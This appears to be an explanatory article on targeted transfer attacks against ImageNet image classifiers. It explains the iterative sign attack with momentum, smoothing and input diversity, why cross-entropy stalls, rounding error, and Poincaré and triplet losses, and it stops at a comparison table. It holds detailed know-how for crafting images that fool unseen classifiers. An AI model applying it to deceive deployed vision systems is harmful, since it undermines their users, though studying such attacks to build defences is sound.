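# Targeted transfer attacks on image classifiers: long optimisation and losses that do not saturate

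## What is a targeted transfer attack, and how is it measured?

A targeted transfer attack makes a small change to an image so that a neural network the attacker has never had access to assigns it a wrong class chosen in advance. The attacker works out the change on a different network, whose internals are open, and relies on it having the same effect on the first. Most research on these attacks concerns classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Until about 2020, researchers thought that these attacks almost never produced the chosen class on the network being attacked.

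*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input modified very slightly to make a classifier misclassify it, often so slightly that a human observer notices nothing. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it predicts the label the attacker picked. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights. In the black-box setting, the attacker lacks them, and in the strictest form cannot even submit test images to see the network's predictions. Transfer attacks are designed for this strictest form. They use an open network to craft images that aim to fool an unseen one. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred transfer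 attacks, calls the open network the surrogate model and the unseen one the victim model.

Measuring success is a matter of counting. Write x′ for an attacked image, y for its true class, t for the target class and f for the victim's prediction. Over a set of attacked images:

targeted success rate = share of images with f(x′) = t

untargeted success rate = share of images with f(x′) ≠ y

The target is never the true class, so every targeted success is also an untargeted success, and the targeted success rate cannot exceed the untargeted rate on the same images. The difference between the two rates is the targeted–untargeted gap. Suppose an attacker perturbs 100 photographs of dogs with "ship" as the target, and the victim labels 70 of them as something other than a dog but only 5 as a ship. The untargeted rate is 70% and the targeted rate is 5%, so the gap is 65 points. An image the victim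 already gets wrong counts as an untargeted success whatever the attacker does, so several of the early papers used only images that all their networks classified correctly.

### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p that sum to 1:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

An attacker wants a toy classifier with three classes to label a picture of a dog as "ship". The attacker raises the ship logit from 1 to 6 without changing the other two.

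| Class | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 5 | 0.867 | 5 | 0.259 |
| cat | 3 | 0.117 | 3 | 0.035 |
| ship (target) | 1 | 0.016 | 6 | 0.705 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three scores would not change either probability column. The logit margin is the target's logit minus a competing class's logit. In this example, the margin against "dog" rises from −4 to +1, and the prediction flips when it crosses zero.

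To improve an attack step by step, the attacker needs a single number to push down. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the same loss that trains the classifier in the first place. For a target class t it is

J = −log pₜ = −zₜ + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

In the example, the loss falls from 4.14 to 0.35. It can never go below zero, and it flattens out, or saturates, as the target's probability approaches 1.

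### The iterative sign attack

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels. Backpropagation through the surrogate yields the gradient ∇J, which gives, for every colour value in the image, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. The standard attack keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the same fixed amount α:

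x′₀ = x,  x′ᵢ₊₁ = Clip( x′ᵢ − α · sign(∇J(x′ᵢ, t)) )

The minus sign is there because the attacker wants to lower the loss for the target class. An untargeted attack uses a plus sign and the true class, to raise the loss for that class. Clip takes any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε and moves it back to the edge of the permitted range. This limits the largest change to any single pixel value (the L∞ norm), but the perturbation may cover the entire image.

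The effect of extra steps depends on the step size α and the perturbation limit ε. With ε = 16 and α = 2, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a pixel value that moves in the same direction at every step reaches its limit after eight steps. A larger iteration budget, the number of gradient steps the attack is allowed, gives the attacker more chances to change which values go up and which go down, but the perturbation still cannot exceed ε. Many early papers set α = ε/T for a budget of T steps, so a value can reach its limit only if all T steps move it in the same direction.

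Attacks that use plain sign steps transfer badly even when they are untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) built untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 (the surrogate) and tested them on the related Inception-v4 (the victim). Ten steps fooled the surrogate on every image and the victim on 22.8% of them. A single large step fooled the surrogate on only 72.3% of images, but the victim on 28.2%. They interpreted this as the iterative attack overfitting to peculiarities of the surrogate that other networks do not share. Three additions meant to counter this overfitting have since become routine.

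**Momentum (MI).** The attacker keeps a running sum g of past gradients and takes the sign of that sum:

gᵢ₊₁ = μ · gᵢ + ∇J(x′ᵢ, t) / ‖∇J(x′ᵢ, t)‖₁,  x′ᵢ₊₁ = Clip( x′ᵢ − α · sign(gᵢ₊₁) )

Gradients vary a good deal in size from step to step, so dividing each by its L1 norm (the sum of its absolute values) puts them on one scale. With the usual decay factor μ = 1, every past gradient counts equally. Successive steps then point in more similar directions, and the attack is less likely to get stuck in a poor local optimum. In the Inception test above, momentum raised untargeted success on the victim from 22.8% to 48.8%.

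**Gradient smoothing (TI).** Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, wanted a perturbation that would still work if the image moved a few pixels. Their reason was that networks with built-in defences rely on different regions of a picture from those that ordinary networks use, so a perturbation tied closely to the surrogate's regions misses. Optimising directly over all shifts of up to k pixels in each direction takes (2k+1)² gradients per step, which is 441 for k = 10. But a convolutional network responds almost identically to slightly shifted copies of an image, so one gradient can stand in for all of them. The attacker computes it once and averages its shifted copies, which amounts to convolving it with a small kernel W:

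x′ᵢ₊₁ = Clip( x′ᵢ − α · sign(W ∗ ∇J(x′ᵢ, t)) )

This blurs the gradient, usually with less weight on larger shifts. Later work found that smaller kernels work better against victim models without special defences.

**Diverse inputs (DI).** Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, borrowed from data augmentation, the practice of training networks on randomly altered copies of their images. Before each gradient computation, with probability p, the attack resizes the current image to a random size and pads it with zeros at random positions:

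x′ᵢ₊₁ = Clip( x′ᵢ − α · sign(∇J(T(x′ᵢ; p), t)) )

Here T is the random transformation. In the experiments, p was 0.5, the new side length was between 299 and 330 pixels, and padding brought every transformed image to 330 × 330. The transfer was again from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, but with different images and a limit of 15. DI raised untargeted success from 14.8% to 35.5%, and DI with momentum reached 63.9%.

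TI applies the same kernel at every step, whereas DI draws a new transformation each time, a difference that becomes important for targeted attacks once they run for hundreds of steps. The three additions fit together in one update. The attacker transforms the image, takes the gradient, smooths it, adds it to the running sum and steps by the sign:

gᵢ₊₁ = μ · gᵢ + W ∗ ∇J(T(x′ᵢ; p), t) / ‖W ∗ ∇J(T(x′ᵢ; p), t)‖₁

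This combination, which papers abbreviate as TMDI or DTMI, is the standard baseline for targeted transfer. It does not specify the loss J, and much of the later work replaces J while keeping the rest.

### The shared test bed

Most papers use the same images, so their results are roughly comparable. The images come from a competition that Google Brain organised for the NIPS 2017 conference, with separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the organisers wanted images that were not in any public dataset, so that entrants could not have tuned their methods to them. The organisers collected new images, labelled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. The development set, which entrants received at the start, has 1,000 images of 299 × 299 pixels, each with a true label and an assigned target label.

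The competition drew its perturbation limit at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255. Later papers mostly used the largest, 16, which lets each pixel value change by up to about 6% of the full brightness range.

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, added the set of networks that much later work on targeted transfer has kept: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3. They chose these four because their designs differ. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow it. VGG-16 is a plain stack of layers, and Inception-v3 runs convolutions of several sizes side by side. Each network serves as surrogate with the other three as victims, which makes twelve surrogate–victim pairs. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the pair, since some networks are much better surrogates than others and some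 are much harder victims.

The difficulty of the attack also depends on the target class. The task is close to an untargeted one if the attacker may pick the class that the victim already ranks second, and far harder if the target is the class ranked last. The labels supplied with the dataset fix one target per image, so researchers can't choose easy targets.

### The belief that targeted attacks do not transfer

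Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) carried out the first large study of targeted transfer on ImageNet networks in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They took 100 images that all five of their networks classified correctly and gave each a target label far in meaning from its true class. They ran 100 steps of Adam, a common optimiser, against one network at a time, with cross-entropy as the loss. The network used to build the attacked images classified all of them as their targets. The other four networks assigned the target label to between 0 and 4% of images. Untargeted attacks with about the same distortion caused errors on 61 to 95% of images across the same pairs of networks.

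A tight perturbation limit cannot explain that result, because the root-mean-square change was about 23 out of 255, more than the later limit of 16 would allow, and increasing it further did not help. Stopping too early is not an obvious explanation either, since the loss on the surrogate had converged by step 100. But the attack lacked two of the three additions described above, gradient smoothing and diverse inputs. It had a form of the third, momentum, because Adam keeps a running average of past gradients.

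Targeted attacks are harder to transfer partly because they have to move the image into the region that a network assigns to one chosen class out of 999 incorrect ones. An untargeted attack only has to move the image out of the true class's region, and Liu and colleagues found that the borders of this region line up well from one network to another. Further from the original image, the location of each class's region differs between networks. When Liu and colleagues mapped predictions on a plane through one photograph that contained one network's gradient direction, no network predicted more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere on the plane.

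Liu and colleagues did get target labels to transfer by attacking several surrogates at once. With four networks as joint surrogates, the fifth predicted the target for 11 to 46% of images, at a still larger distortion of about 30. Their negative result for a single surrogate remained, and later papers stated it more strongly. In their appendix on targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues for the claim that fooling a black-box ImageNet network from one surrogate is "impossible", and move directly to ensembles. Using six surrogates, momentum, 20 steps and a perturbation limit of 48, three times the usual limit today, they reached success rates of 11 to 18% on ordinary victims and under 1% on victims trained to resist attacks.

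The same group won both attack tracks of the NIPS competition, with normalised scores of 0.78 for the untargeted attack and 0.40 for the targeted one. The 0.40 probably reflects little transfer, because the group reported seeing no targeted transfer. They therefore attacked widely used public networks, presumably hoping that many defenders had built on them. The competition's time limit also discouraged long runs. Kurakin and colleagues allowed 500 seconds per batch of 100 images, and the winning targeted attack typically took 392 seconds to run 20 or 40 steps against a handful of networks.

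Researchers kept using short runs after the time limit was gone. In 2020 Li, Deng and colleagues, in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, still described existing methods as powerless in the black-box targeted case, and they tracked their own attack over 20 steps. Zhao and colleagues observe that work on targeted transfer had typically stopped at 20 steps or fewer, as had work on untargeted attacks, which converge quickly. The benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in 2026 instead gives untargeted attacks 10 steps and targeted attacks 300, with the same 1,000 images and the same perturbation limit of 16 for both.

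## Why does cross-entropy stop improving a targeted attack?

Short runs were only part of the problem, because with cross-entropy most of the extra steps in a long run achieve little. *Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) ran the standard baseline with cross-entropy on ResNet-50 and tested the images on VGG-16. The targeted success rate was 17.4% after 20 steps, 27.6% after 100 and 29.1% after 300, so the last 200 steps added only 1.5 percentage points. Once the surrogate gives the target class a probability near 1, the gradient shrinks by many orders of magnitude. This is the usual explanation for the stall, but it can't be the whole explanation because the standard baseline discards the size of the gradient at every step.

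### The gradient, logit by logit

Cross-entropy, J = −zₜ + log Σₖ exp(zₖ), has two terms. The derivative of the first with respect to zₜ is −1, and that of the second with respect to any logit zᵢ is the softmax probability pᵢ. Together:

∂J/∂zₜ = pₜ − 1,  ∂J/∂zᵢ = pᵢ for every other class i

A step that lowers the loss therefore pushes the target's logit up with strength 1 − pₜ and each rival's logit down with strength pᵢ. In the earlier toy example, the initial pushes are 0.984 up on "ship", 0.867 down on "dog" and 0.117 down on "cat". Once the ship logit has risen from 1 to 6, these pushes fall to 0.295, 0.259 and 0.035. All three shrink to about 30% of their initial strength, so their proportions stay the same.

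With only two classes, the size of the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the target logit depends only on the logit margin m: 1 − pₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(m)).

| Logit margin | Target probability pₜ | Push on the target logit, 1 − pₜ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 |

With 1,000 classes the gradient is larger, because 1 − pₜ adds up the probabilities of the 999 other classes. If all of them were 10 points below the target, 1 − pₜ would be 0.043, compared with 0.000045 for a single other class. But once the target is well ahead, every further 2.3 points of margin over all the other classes still cut the gradient about tenfold.

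### A step that ignores size

Li and colleagues gave this derivation in 2020 and concluded that the gradient tends to vanish as a targeted attack proceeds. Zhao and colleagues repeated it and contrasted cross-entropy with the logit loss, J = −zₜ, whose derivative with respect to the target logit is −1 however confident the surrogate becomes. They also plotted both losses during an attack on ResNet-50, averaged over 100 images. Cross-entropy quickly approached zero, while the logit loss kept falling and its gradients stayed relatively large. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) still lists gradient vanishing among the problems peculiar to targeted attacks.

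The trouble with it is the sign step. Multiply the gradient by any positive number c and its signs stay the same, so every pixel value still moves by α, whether the gradient's entries are near 1 or near a billionth. Momentum could have let the size back in, but c also cancels when the standard baseline divides by the L1 norm:

c∇J / ‖c∇J‖₁ = ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁

Gradient smoothing is a weighted average, so multiplying the gradient by a positive number multiplies the smoothed gradient by the same number. In exact arithmetic, an attacker could therefore multiply the gradient by a different positive number at every step and still produce an identical image.

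The shrinking factor in cross-entropy is a number of this kind. Compare cross-entropy with a loss that leaves the target out of the sum:

L = −zₜ + log Σₖ≠ₜ exp(zₖ)

The negative log-odds of the target class has no lower bound, and it falls by 1 for every extra point of margin over all the other classes. Its gradient is the gradient of cross-entropy divided by 1 − pₜ, so the two gradients point in the same direction for every image. Under the standard baseline with exact arithmetic, the two losses therefore produce identical attacks, even though only cross-entropy saturates.

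Li and colleagues acknowledged that dividing by the norm brings all gradients to the same magnitude, but objected that a weak gradient then counts as much as a strong one. They argued that, combined with momentum, this makes successive steps too similar, an effect they called noise curing. This objection concerns the direction of the accumulated gradient, so it is separate from the complaint that the gradient is too small.

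The experiments also suggest that the gradient's size matters little. Zhao and colleagues varied the step size α and found that transfer changed little with any of their three losses, improving only slightly with larger steps. Weng and colleagues found that cross-entropy on logits divided by 100, whose gradient is about a hundredth of the logit loss's, transfers about as well as the logit loss. *S4ST* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) provides more indirect evidence. It kept the loss fixed, compared random image transformations of the same general kind as diverse inputs, and averaged the gradient's size over 900 steps and 1,000 images. Within a method, stronger settings often brought both larger gradients and better transfer, but across methods gradient size and transfer were only weakly correlated.

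### Which way the gradient points

A classifier's last layer turns a vector of features φ into logits, zᵢ = Wᵢ·φ + bᵢ, where Wᵢ holds the weights for class i. Weng and colleagues wrote the gradient of cross-entropy at this layer as −Σᵢ pᵢ(Wₜ − Wᵢ), and observed that each term fades as the rivals' probabilities approach zero. Taking out the common factor separates size from direction:

∂J/∂φ = −(1 − pₜ) · [ Wₜ − Σᵢ≠ₜ qᵢWᵢ ],  where qᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pₜ)

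The qᵢ are the rivals' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. Backpropagation from the features to the pixels is linear in the gradient it starts from, so the factor 1 − pₜ scales every pixel's gradient equally, and taking the sign removes it. That leaves the bracket, which is the target's weights minus a weighted average of the rivals' weights.

The target's logit does not affect that average. In the toy example, "dog" has a weight of 0.88 and "cat" 0.12, both before and after the ship logit rises. A rival's weight falls exponentially as its logit drops below that of the strongest rival. A rival 3 points below gets 5% of the strongest one's weight, and a rival 10 points below gets less than a twenty-thousandth. So cross-entropy mostly moves the features towards the target and away from its one or two nearest rivals. The logit loss has only Wₜ in place of the bracket.

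Late in an attack, the nearest rivals are probably classes that resemble the target, such as "tiger cat" when the target is "tabby cat". Subtracting the rival's weights from the target's cancels much of what the two classes share and leaves the features the surrogate uses to tell them apart. Another network may use different features. The logit loss also keeps pushing on the shared, generic features. This would explain why the later steps of a cross-entropy attack transfer so poorly, but it is a conjecture. A clean test would run the log-odds loss L on an ordinary victim in high precision, alongside cross-entropy and the logit loss. If the gradient's direction is the cause, L should do about as badly as cross-entropy.

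Zhao and colleagues ran something close to that test. The C&W loss, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, compares the target's logit with that of the strongest rival only:

J = maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ

The C&W loss normally has a cap, beyond which extra margin no longer counts. Without the cap, its gradient with respect to the logits never shrinks, and it points in the direction that cross-entropy's gradient approaches when a single rival class dominates. The logit loss far outperformed the C&W loss at every setting of the cap, and removing the cap worked no better than a well-chosen cap. This is good evidence that a gradient of constant size is not enough. Zhao and colleagues suggested that pushing other classes down is unnecessary and may get in the way of raising the target's logit. The C&W loss is an imperfect stand-in for cross-entropy, though, since it converged slowly and trailed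 even cross-entropy early in the run.

### When size does matter

The cancellation depends on how the standard baseline is put together, and several common variations break it.

Small gradients can weaken an attack that uses momentum without dividing each gradient by its size. If the attacker adds up raw gradients, one from the start of the run, when 1 − pₜ is 0.9, counts 360 times as much as a later one, when 1 − pₜ is 0.0025. The late gradients can then hardly change the sign of the sum. Li and colleagues' algorithm, as printed, adds raw gradients, which would have put cross-entropy at a real disadvantage. Adam, the optimiser that Liu, Chen and colleagues used in their 2016 experiments, has a similar weakness. It divides a short running average of the gradients by a much longer running average of their size, so its steps shrink when the gradients shrink quickly. Some of the near-zero transfer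 they reported may therefore have occurred because the gradient had become too small to move the image.

Gradient size can also matter again when the attack uses several surrogates at once. If the attacker averages the surrogates' losses, each surrogate's gradient is scaled by its own factor 1 − pₜ. A surrogate with a factor of 0.5 then counts about 100 times as much as one with a factor of 0.005, so the attack works almost entirely on whichever network is not yet fooled. Li and colleagues avoided this by averaging the logits before applying a single softmax, which leaves one factor for the whole group.

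Some attacks add a second term to the loss. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025), which concerns object recognition in remote-sensing images, penalises perturbations that are not smooth and pairs this penalty with the logit loss, partly to mitigate gradient vanishing. The concern is justified here because the penalty's gradient does not shrink along with 1 − pₜ. If the penalty were paired with cross-entropy, its gradient would gradually dominate the sum, and the later steps of the attack would mainly smooth the perturbation.

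### Rounding error

The cancellation described so far assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round, and this matters in the subtraction pₜ − 1. In the usual 32-bit format, the largest number below 1 is about 0.00000006 away from it. Once 1 − pₜ is less than half of that, which happens at a two-class margin of about 17, the computer stores pₜ as exactly 1 and the target's entry in the gradient becomes exactly 0. The rivals' entries stay nonzero, because floating-point formats represent numbers close to zero much more finely than numbers close to 1. The gradient then pushes the rivals down without pushing the target up, and the sign step follows this distorted direction at full size. In 16-bit arithmetic, this happens at a margin of about 8.

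Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) derived a bound on this kind of error in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. For a targeted attack that already succeeds on the network it is using, they take the part of the gradient that widens the margin over the strongest rival class. The size of this part is 1 − pₜ times the size of the margin's gradient. The bound is the largest possible rounding error divided by the size of this part. They take the largest rounding error to be 2⁻²³ in 32-bit arithmetic and 2⁻¹⁰ in 16-bit arithmetic. If the margin's gradient has size 1 and there are two classes, the bound gives the following worst cases.

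| Logit margin | Relative error, 32-bit | Relative error, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.26% | over 100% |
| 20 | over 100% | over 100% |

These figures are pessimistic because they use the same absolute error for every gradient. That is right for the subtraction from 1, but most other rounding errors shrink with the numbers involved. Yu and colleagues also consider underflow, where a number becomes too small to represent and turns into zero. A rival's exponential underflows when its logit is 16.6 points below the reference logit in 16-bit arithmetic, or 103.3 points below in 32-bit arithmetic. The rival then has no influence on the gradient.

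Their remedy is to rescale the logits before each step to minimise the bound, which for two classes means a rescaled margin of about 1.28. They tested it on untargeted white-box attacks against networks trained to resist them. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the network's accuracy after 100 steps was 79.1% with ordinary cross-entropy and 40.1% with the rescaled version. Rescaling also changes the weights of the rival classes, which could explain a gain without any improvement in precision. But the C&W loss, which follows only the nearest rival and does no rescaling, also reduced accuracy to 40.1%, so the 39-point gap probably comes from a numerical failure rather than a difference in direction. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 defences they attacked under the same perturbation limit, the rescaled loss lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points more than ordinary cross-entropy did.

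*Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives another hint that numerical precision can matter in practice. It blames weaker attacks on averaging the loss over a batch, which divides each image's gradient by the number of images. Dividing by a constant could weaken a plain sign step only through rounding. The paper repeats its experiments in 16-bit arithmetic to connect the weakening with vanishing gradients. Its experiments include no targeted or transfer attacks.

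### What happens to the logits during an attack

Weng and colleagues tracked the logits of 50 randomly chosen images over 300 attack steps on ResNet-50. They plotted the average logit of the target class and of the two highest-scoring other classes, along with the target's average margin over the 20 highest-scoring other classes.

Under cross-entropy, the three logits and the margin all rise steeply in the first few steps. The margin then levels off, and the logits begin to fall together. Li and colleagues proposed replacing cross-entropy with a combination of Poincaré and triplet losses, which produces nearly the same curves, except that the margin takes slightly longer to level off. Under the logit loss, the target's logit and the margin both keep growing to the end of the run, and the other classes' logits also rise considerably. In the plots published by Weng and colleagues, the axis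 runs to about 30 for cross-entropy and about 175 for the logit loss.

The logits fall together, which is consistent with the formula for cross-entropy. The loss depends only on the differences between logits, so lowering them all by the same amount does not change it.

Weng and colleagues attribute the flat margin to softmax, which gives the target a probability pₜ of nearly 1 at a margin such as 10. This can't be the full explanation under sign steps with normalised momentum, because the attack keeps taking full-size steps. Rounding seems to be a minor factor, at least in 32-bit arithmetic, where the worst-case relative error in 1 − pₜ at a margin of 10 is about a quarter of a percent. The nearest rival is also closer than the average of the 20 rivals in the plots, which makes 1 − pₜ larger and the relative error smaller. Some images may still have reached margins where rounding does damage,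 and an average over 50 images would hide them.

That leaves the direction of the gradient. Cross-entropy's direction favours the margin over the nearest rivals, yet the logit loss, which ignores the rivals, ends up with a much larger margin. The length of the feature vector φ may explain this. Apart from the constant bᵢ, doubling the length of φ without changing its direction doubles every logit, and so every margin. The logit loss favours longer features whenever they point towards the target, and the rise in the other classes' logits suggests that something like this happens. Cross-entropy depends on the differences between the target and its closest rivals, so it gains less from longer features. Weng and colleagues did not plot the length of the features, so this also remains a guess.

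### From a larger margin to better transfer

Weng and colleagues argue that a larger margin helps an attack transfer because the borders between classes differ from one network to another. An image that the surrogate only just classifies as the target may fall on the wrong side of the victim's border, and a larger margin makes this less likely. Their comparison of losses is consistent with this. After 300 steps, the success rates from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 were 29.1% for cross-entropy, 34.7% for the Poincaré and triplet losses and 62.4% for the logit loss, and the margin was still growing only under the logit loss. But the three losses also differ in gradient direction, so the comparison can't show that the margin itself caused the improvement.

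Larger logits do not always mean better transfer. Cross-entropy on logits divided by 5 transfers better from ResNet-50 than the logit loss, although its plotted logits reach only about 120, compared with about 175. A later paper from the same group, *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), considers the spread of the logits as well as the margin. A lead of 10 points means much more when all the logits lie within 20 points of each other than when they range over 200. The paper suggests that networks with similar logit distributions are likely to share more of their decision boundaries, but this explanation for the better transfer is also a conjecture.

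A loss that does not saturate is not enough by itself. Liu, Peng and colleagues found that the specialised losses fail when the attacker leaves out random input transformations. With only momentum and gradient smoothing, the surrogate's confidence in the target quickly approached 1 while the victims' confidence stayed far lower. Transforming the image at each step narrowed the gap.

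## What did the Poincaré and triplet losses fix?

Li and colleagues traced the poor transfer of targeted attacks to two faults and designed a loss term to correct each. In their 20-step test, the new loss clearly outperformed cross-entropy. When Zhao and colleagues ran both losses for 100 steps on similar networks, cross-entropy performed better.

### Noise curing

The first fault is noise curing, in which old gradients dominate the momentum sum and successive updates become too similar. Li and colleagues thought noise curing helped untargeted attacks, which only have to keep moving away from the true class. But a targeted attack has to find a minimum and may need to change direction late in the run.

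Suppose the attacker adds up 20 raw gradients with a decay factor of 1. If the gradients shrink steadily to an eighth of their initial size, the last one makes up about 1.5% of the combined size of all 20. Its share is 5% if the size stays constant and about 7% if the size doubles over the run.

On ten images, Li and colleagues found that the gradient of cross-entropy shrank over 20 steps, while the gradient of their Poincaré loss grew slightly. Successive perturbations were also less alike with the Poincaré loss. However, the surrogates' average probability for the target class was at most 0.7, where the scale of the published plot ends, so cross-entropy had not saturated on the average image.

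With normalised gradients, the newest gradient contributes 5% of the accumulated momentum at step 20 and 0.3% at step 300, whatever the loss. Attacks using the logit loss still improve for hundreds of steps despite this dilution. Old momentum may slow a targeted attack, but it can't explain why cross-entropy stalls and the logit loss does not.

### The Poincaré distance

The Poincaré ball is a model of hyperbolic geometry that fits an infinite space inside a ball of radius 1. Equal steps on paper cover more and more distance towards the edge, and the edge itself is infinitely far away. The distance between two points u and v is

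d(u, v) = arccosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)) )

Li and colleagues used this distance between the surrogate's output and the target label as the loss. Both had to lie inside the ball, which took two adjustments. They divided the logits z by their L1 norm. The label is a one-hot vector eₜ, with 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class, so it has length 1 and sits exactly on the edge. They moved it slightly inwards by subtracting a small constant ξ = 0.0001 and replacing negative entries with 0:

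u = z / ‖z‖₁,  v = max(eₜ − ξ, 0)

Zhao and colleagues give ξ as 0.00001. The difference hardly matters, because far from the target it adds a nearly constant 2.3 to the distance and barely changes the gradient.

The gradient grows near the edge of the Poincaré ball because 1 − ‖u‖² approaches zero there, so a small change in u changes the distance greatly. With two classes that both have positive logits, the target's share is its logit divided by the sum of the two.

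| Logits (target, rival) | Target's share | Distance to target | Fall in distance per unit of share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 9.90 | 4 |
| 9, 1 | 0.9 | 7.71 | 11 |
| 99, 1 | 0.99 | 5.31 | 101 |
| 999, 1 | 0.999 | 3.00 | 996 |

Cross-entropy has the opposite pattern, with a gradient that fades as the surrogate becomes surer of the target.

But an ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, and the share is computed from logits rather than softmax probabilities. Suppose all 1,000 logits are 1, and the attack raises the target's logit to 30, about the top of the scale in the published plots for cross-entropy. Softmax then gives the target a probability within a billionth of 1, but its share of the logits is only 2.9%, because the other 999 add up to 999. The distance falls from 9.90 to 9.85, and its slope with respect to the share is 2.0 at both points. The output is still near the centre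 of the ball, where the gradient barely grows.

These logits are invented, but the result is consistent with a plot by Zhao and colleagues, in which the combined Poincaré and triplet loss stays almost flat during an attack. The mild growth in the pixel gradients that Li and colleagues measured may therefore have come from the networks' layers rather than the geometry of the Poincaré ball.

The Poincaré loss also changes the gradient's direction, and this change remains after the sign step. Near the centre of the ball, reducing the distance mostly means raising the target's share, which pushes the target's logit up and every other logit towards zero. When the target's share is 2.9%, the push on each other logit is about 3% as strong as the push on the target's. The Poincaré loss therefore acts on all 999 other classes, while cross-entropy acts mainly on the target's one or two closest competitors.

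Doubling all the logits doubles every logit margin but leaves u unchanged, so the attack gains nothing from scaling up all the logits together. This probably helps explain why the margin is flat in Weng and colleagues' plot for the combined loss.

### The triplet term

The second fault is that the attacked image may stay too close to its true class. Cross-entropy uses only the target label, and Li and colleagues found that the victim often still recognised the original object. In *Enhancing Targeted Transferability via Suppressing High-Confidence Labels*, for example, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues attacked a picture of a bulbul, a songbird, with "church" as the target. The confidence in "bulbul" fell from 0.96 to 0 on the surrogate, ResNet-50, but was still 0.87 on the victim, Inception-v3.

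A triplet loss normally compares an example with a second one that should be close to it and a third that should be far away. Li and colleagues had no extra images to compare, so they used the logits, the target label and the true label. They measured closeness by angle, which ignores the overall size of the logits:

D(z, t) = 1 − |zₜ| / ‖z‖₂

Here ‖z‖₂ is the ordinary length of the logit vector. With y as the true class, the triplet term and the full loss are

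L_trip = max( 0, D(z, t) − D(z, y) + γ ) = max( 0, (|z_y| − |zₜ|) / ‖z‖₂ + γ )

L = d(u, v) + λ · L_trip

The margin γ is 0.007 and the weight λ is 0.01. In the earlier example, the logits were 5 for dog (the true class), 3 for cat and 1 for ship (the target). The triplet term is then (5 − 1)/5.92 + 0.007, or about 0.68. Once the ship logit reaches 6, the target leads and the term is exactly 0.

The triplet loss's margin of 0.007 is very small. In the invented 1,000-class case, where the target's logit is 30 and the others are 1, the logit vector has a length of about 44, so the triplet term vanishes once the target's logit exceeds the true class's by about 0.3 (0.007 × 44). It then has no gradient, even if another network is likely to predict the true class. The term therefore works mainly early in the run, or on images that have not yet fooled the surrogate.

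The absolute value also limits the term, because the angle to the true label is widest when the true class's logit is zero, and a negative logit counts as similarity again. Zeng and colleagues describe this as pushing the output at right angles to the true label, and proposed pushing it in the opposite direction to the label instead. Their loss, −(zₜ − 0.2·z_y), keeps lowering the true class's logit after the target class has the highest logit. When combined with a step that suppresses other high-scoring classes, it averaged 67.9% on ensembles of dissimilar networks, against 65.0% for the plain logit loss. *On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) also warns that the true class's logit may rise under the logit loss unless the attacker suppresses it. The diagnosis of the second fault therefore seems correct, even if the triplet term did little to fix it.

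### The original test

Li and colleagues used six ordinary ImageNet networks, three Inception networks and three ResNets. They attacked five at a time, averaging their logits, and tested the images on the sixth. They limited the perturbation to 16 and allowed 20 iterations. The targeted success rates, averaged over the six held-out networks, were as follows:

| Loss | With diverse inputs | With gradient smoothing |
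|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 29.1% | 30.6% |
| Poincaré | 35.9% | 38.3% |
| Poincaré and triplet | 38.0% | 39.4% |

Most of the gain came from the Poincaré distance, but using it alone left more images that the victim model still classified correctly. Adding the triplet term reduced that number.

The test also included three adversarially trained victims, networks whose training had included attacked images. For these, Li and colleagues held out one of the nine networks at a time, so the surrogates included other adversarially trained networks. With diverse inputs, the full loss reached 1.2 to 1.5%, against 0.5 to 1.1% for cross-entropy. With gradient smoothing, it reached 8.4 to 18.1%, against 6.1 to 13.7%. Smoothing the gradient helped far more here than changing the loss.

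### The retest with more steps

Zhao and colleagues repeated the ensemble test with networks of the same six types, using the standard baseline for every loss. The losses had these average success rates on the held-out victims.

| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 51.6% | 87.7% |
| Poincaré and triplet | 56.8% | 84.4% |
| Logit | 57.8% | 88.1% |

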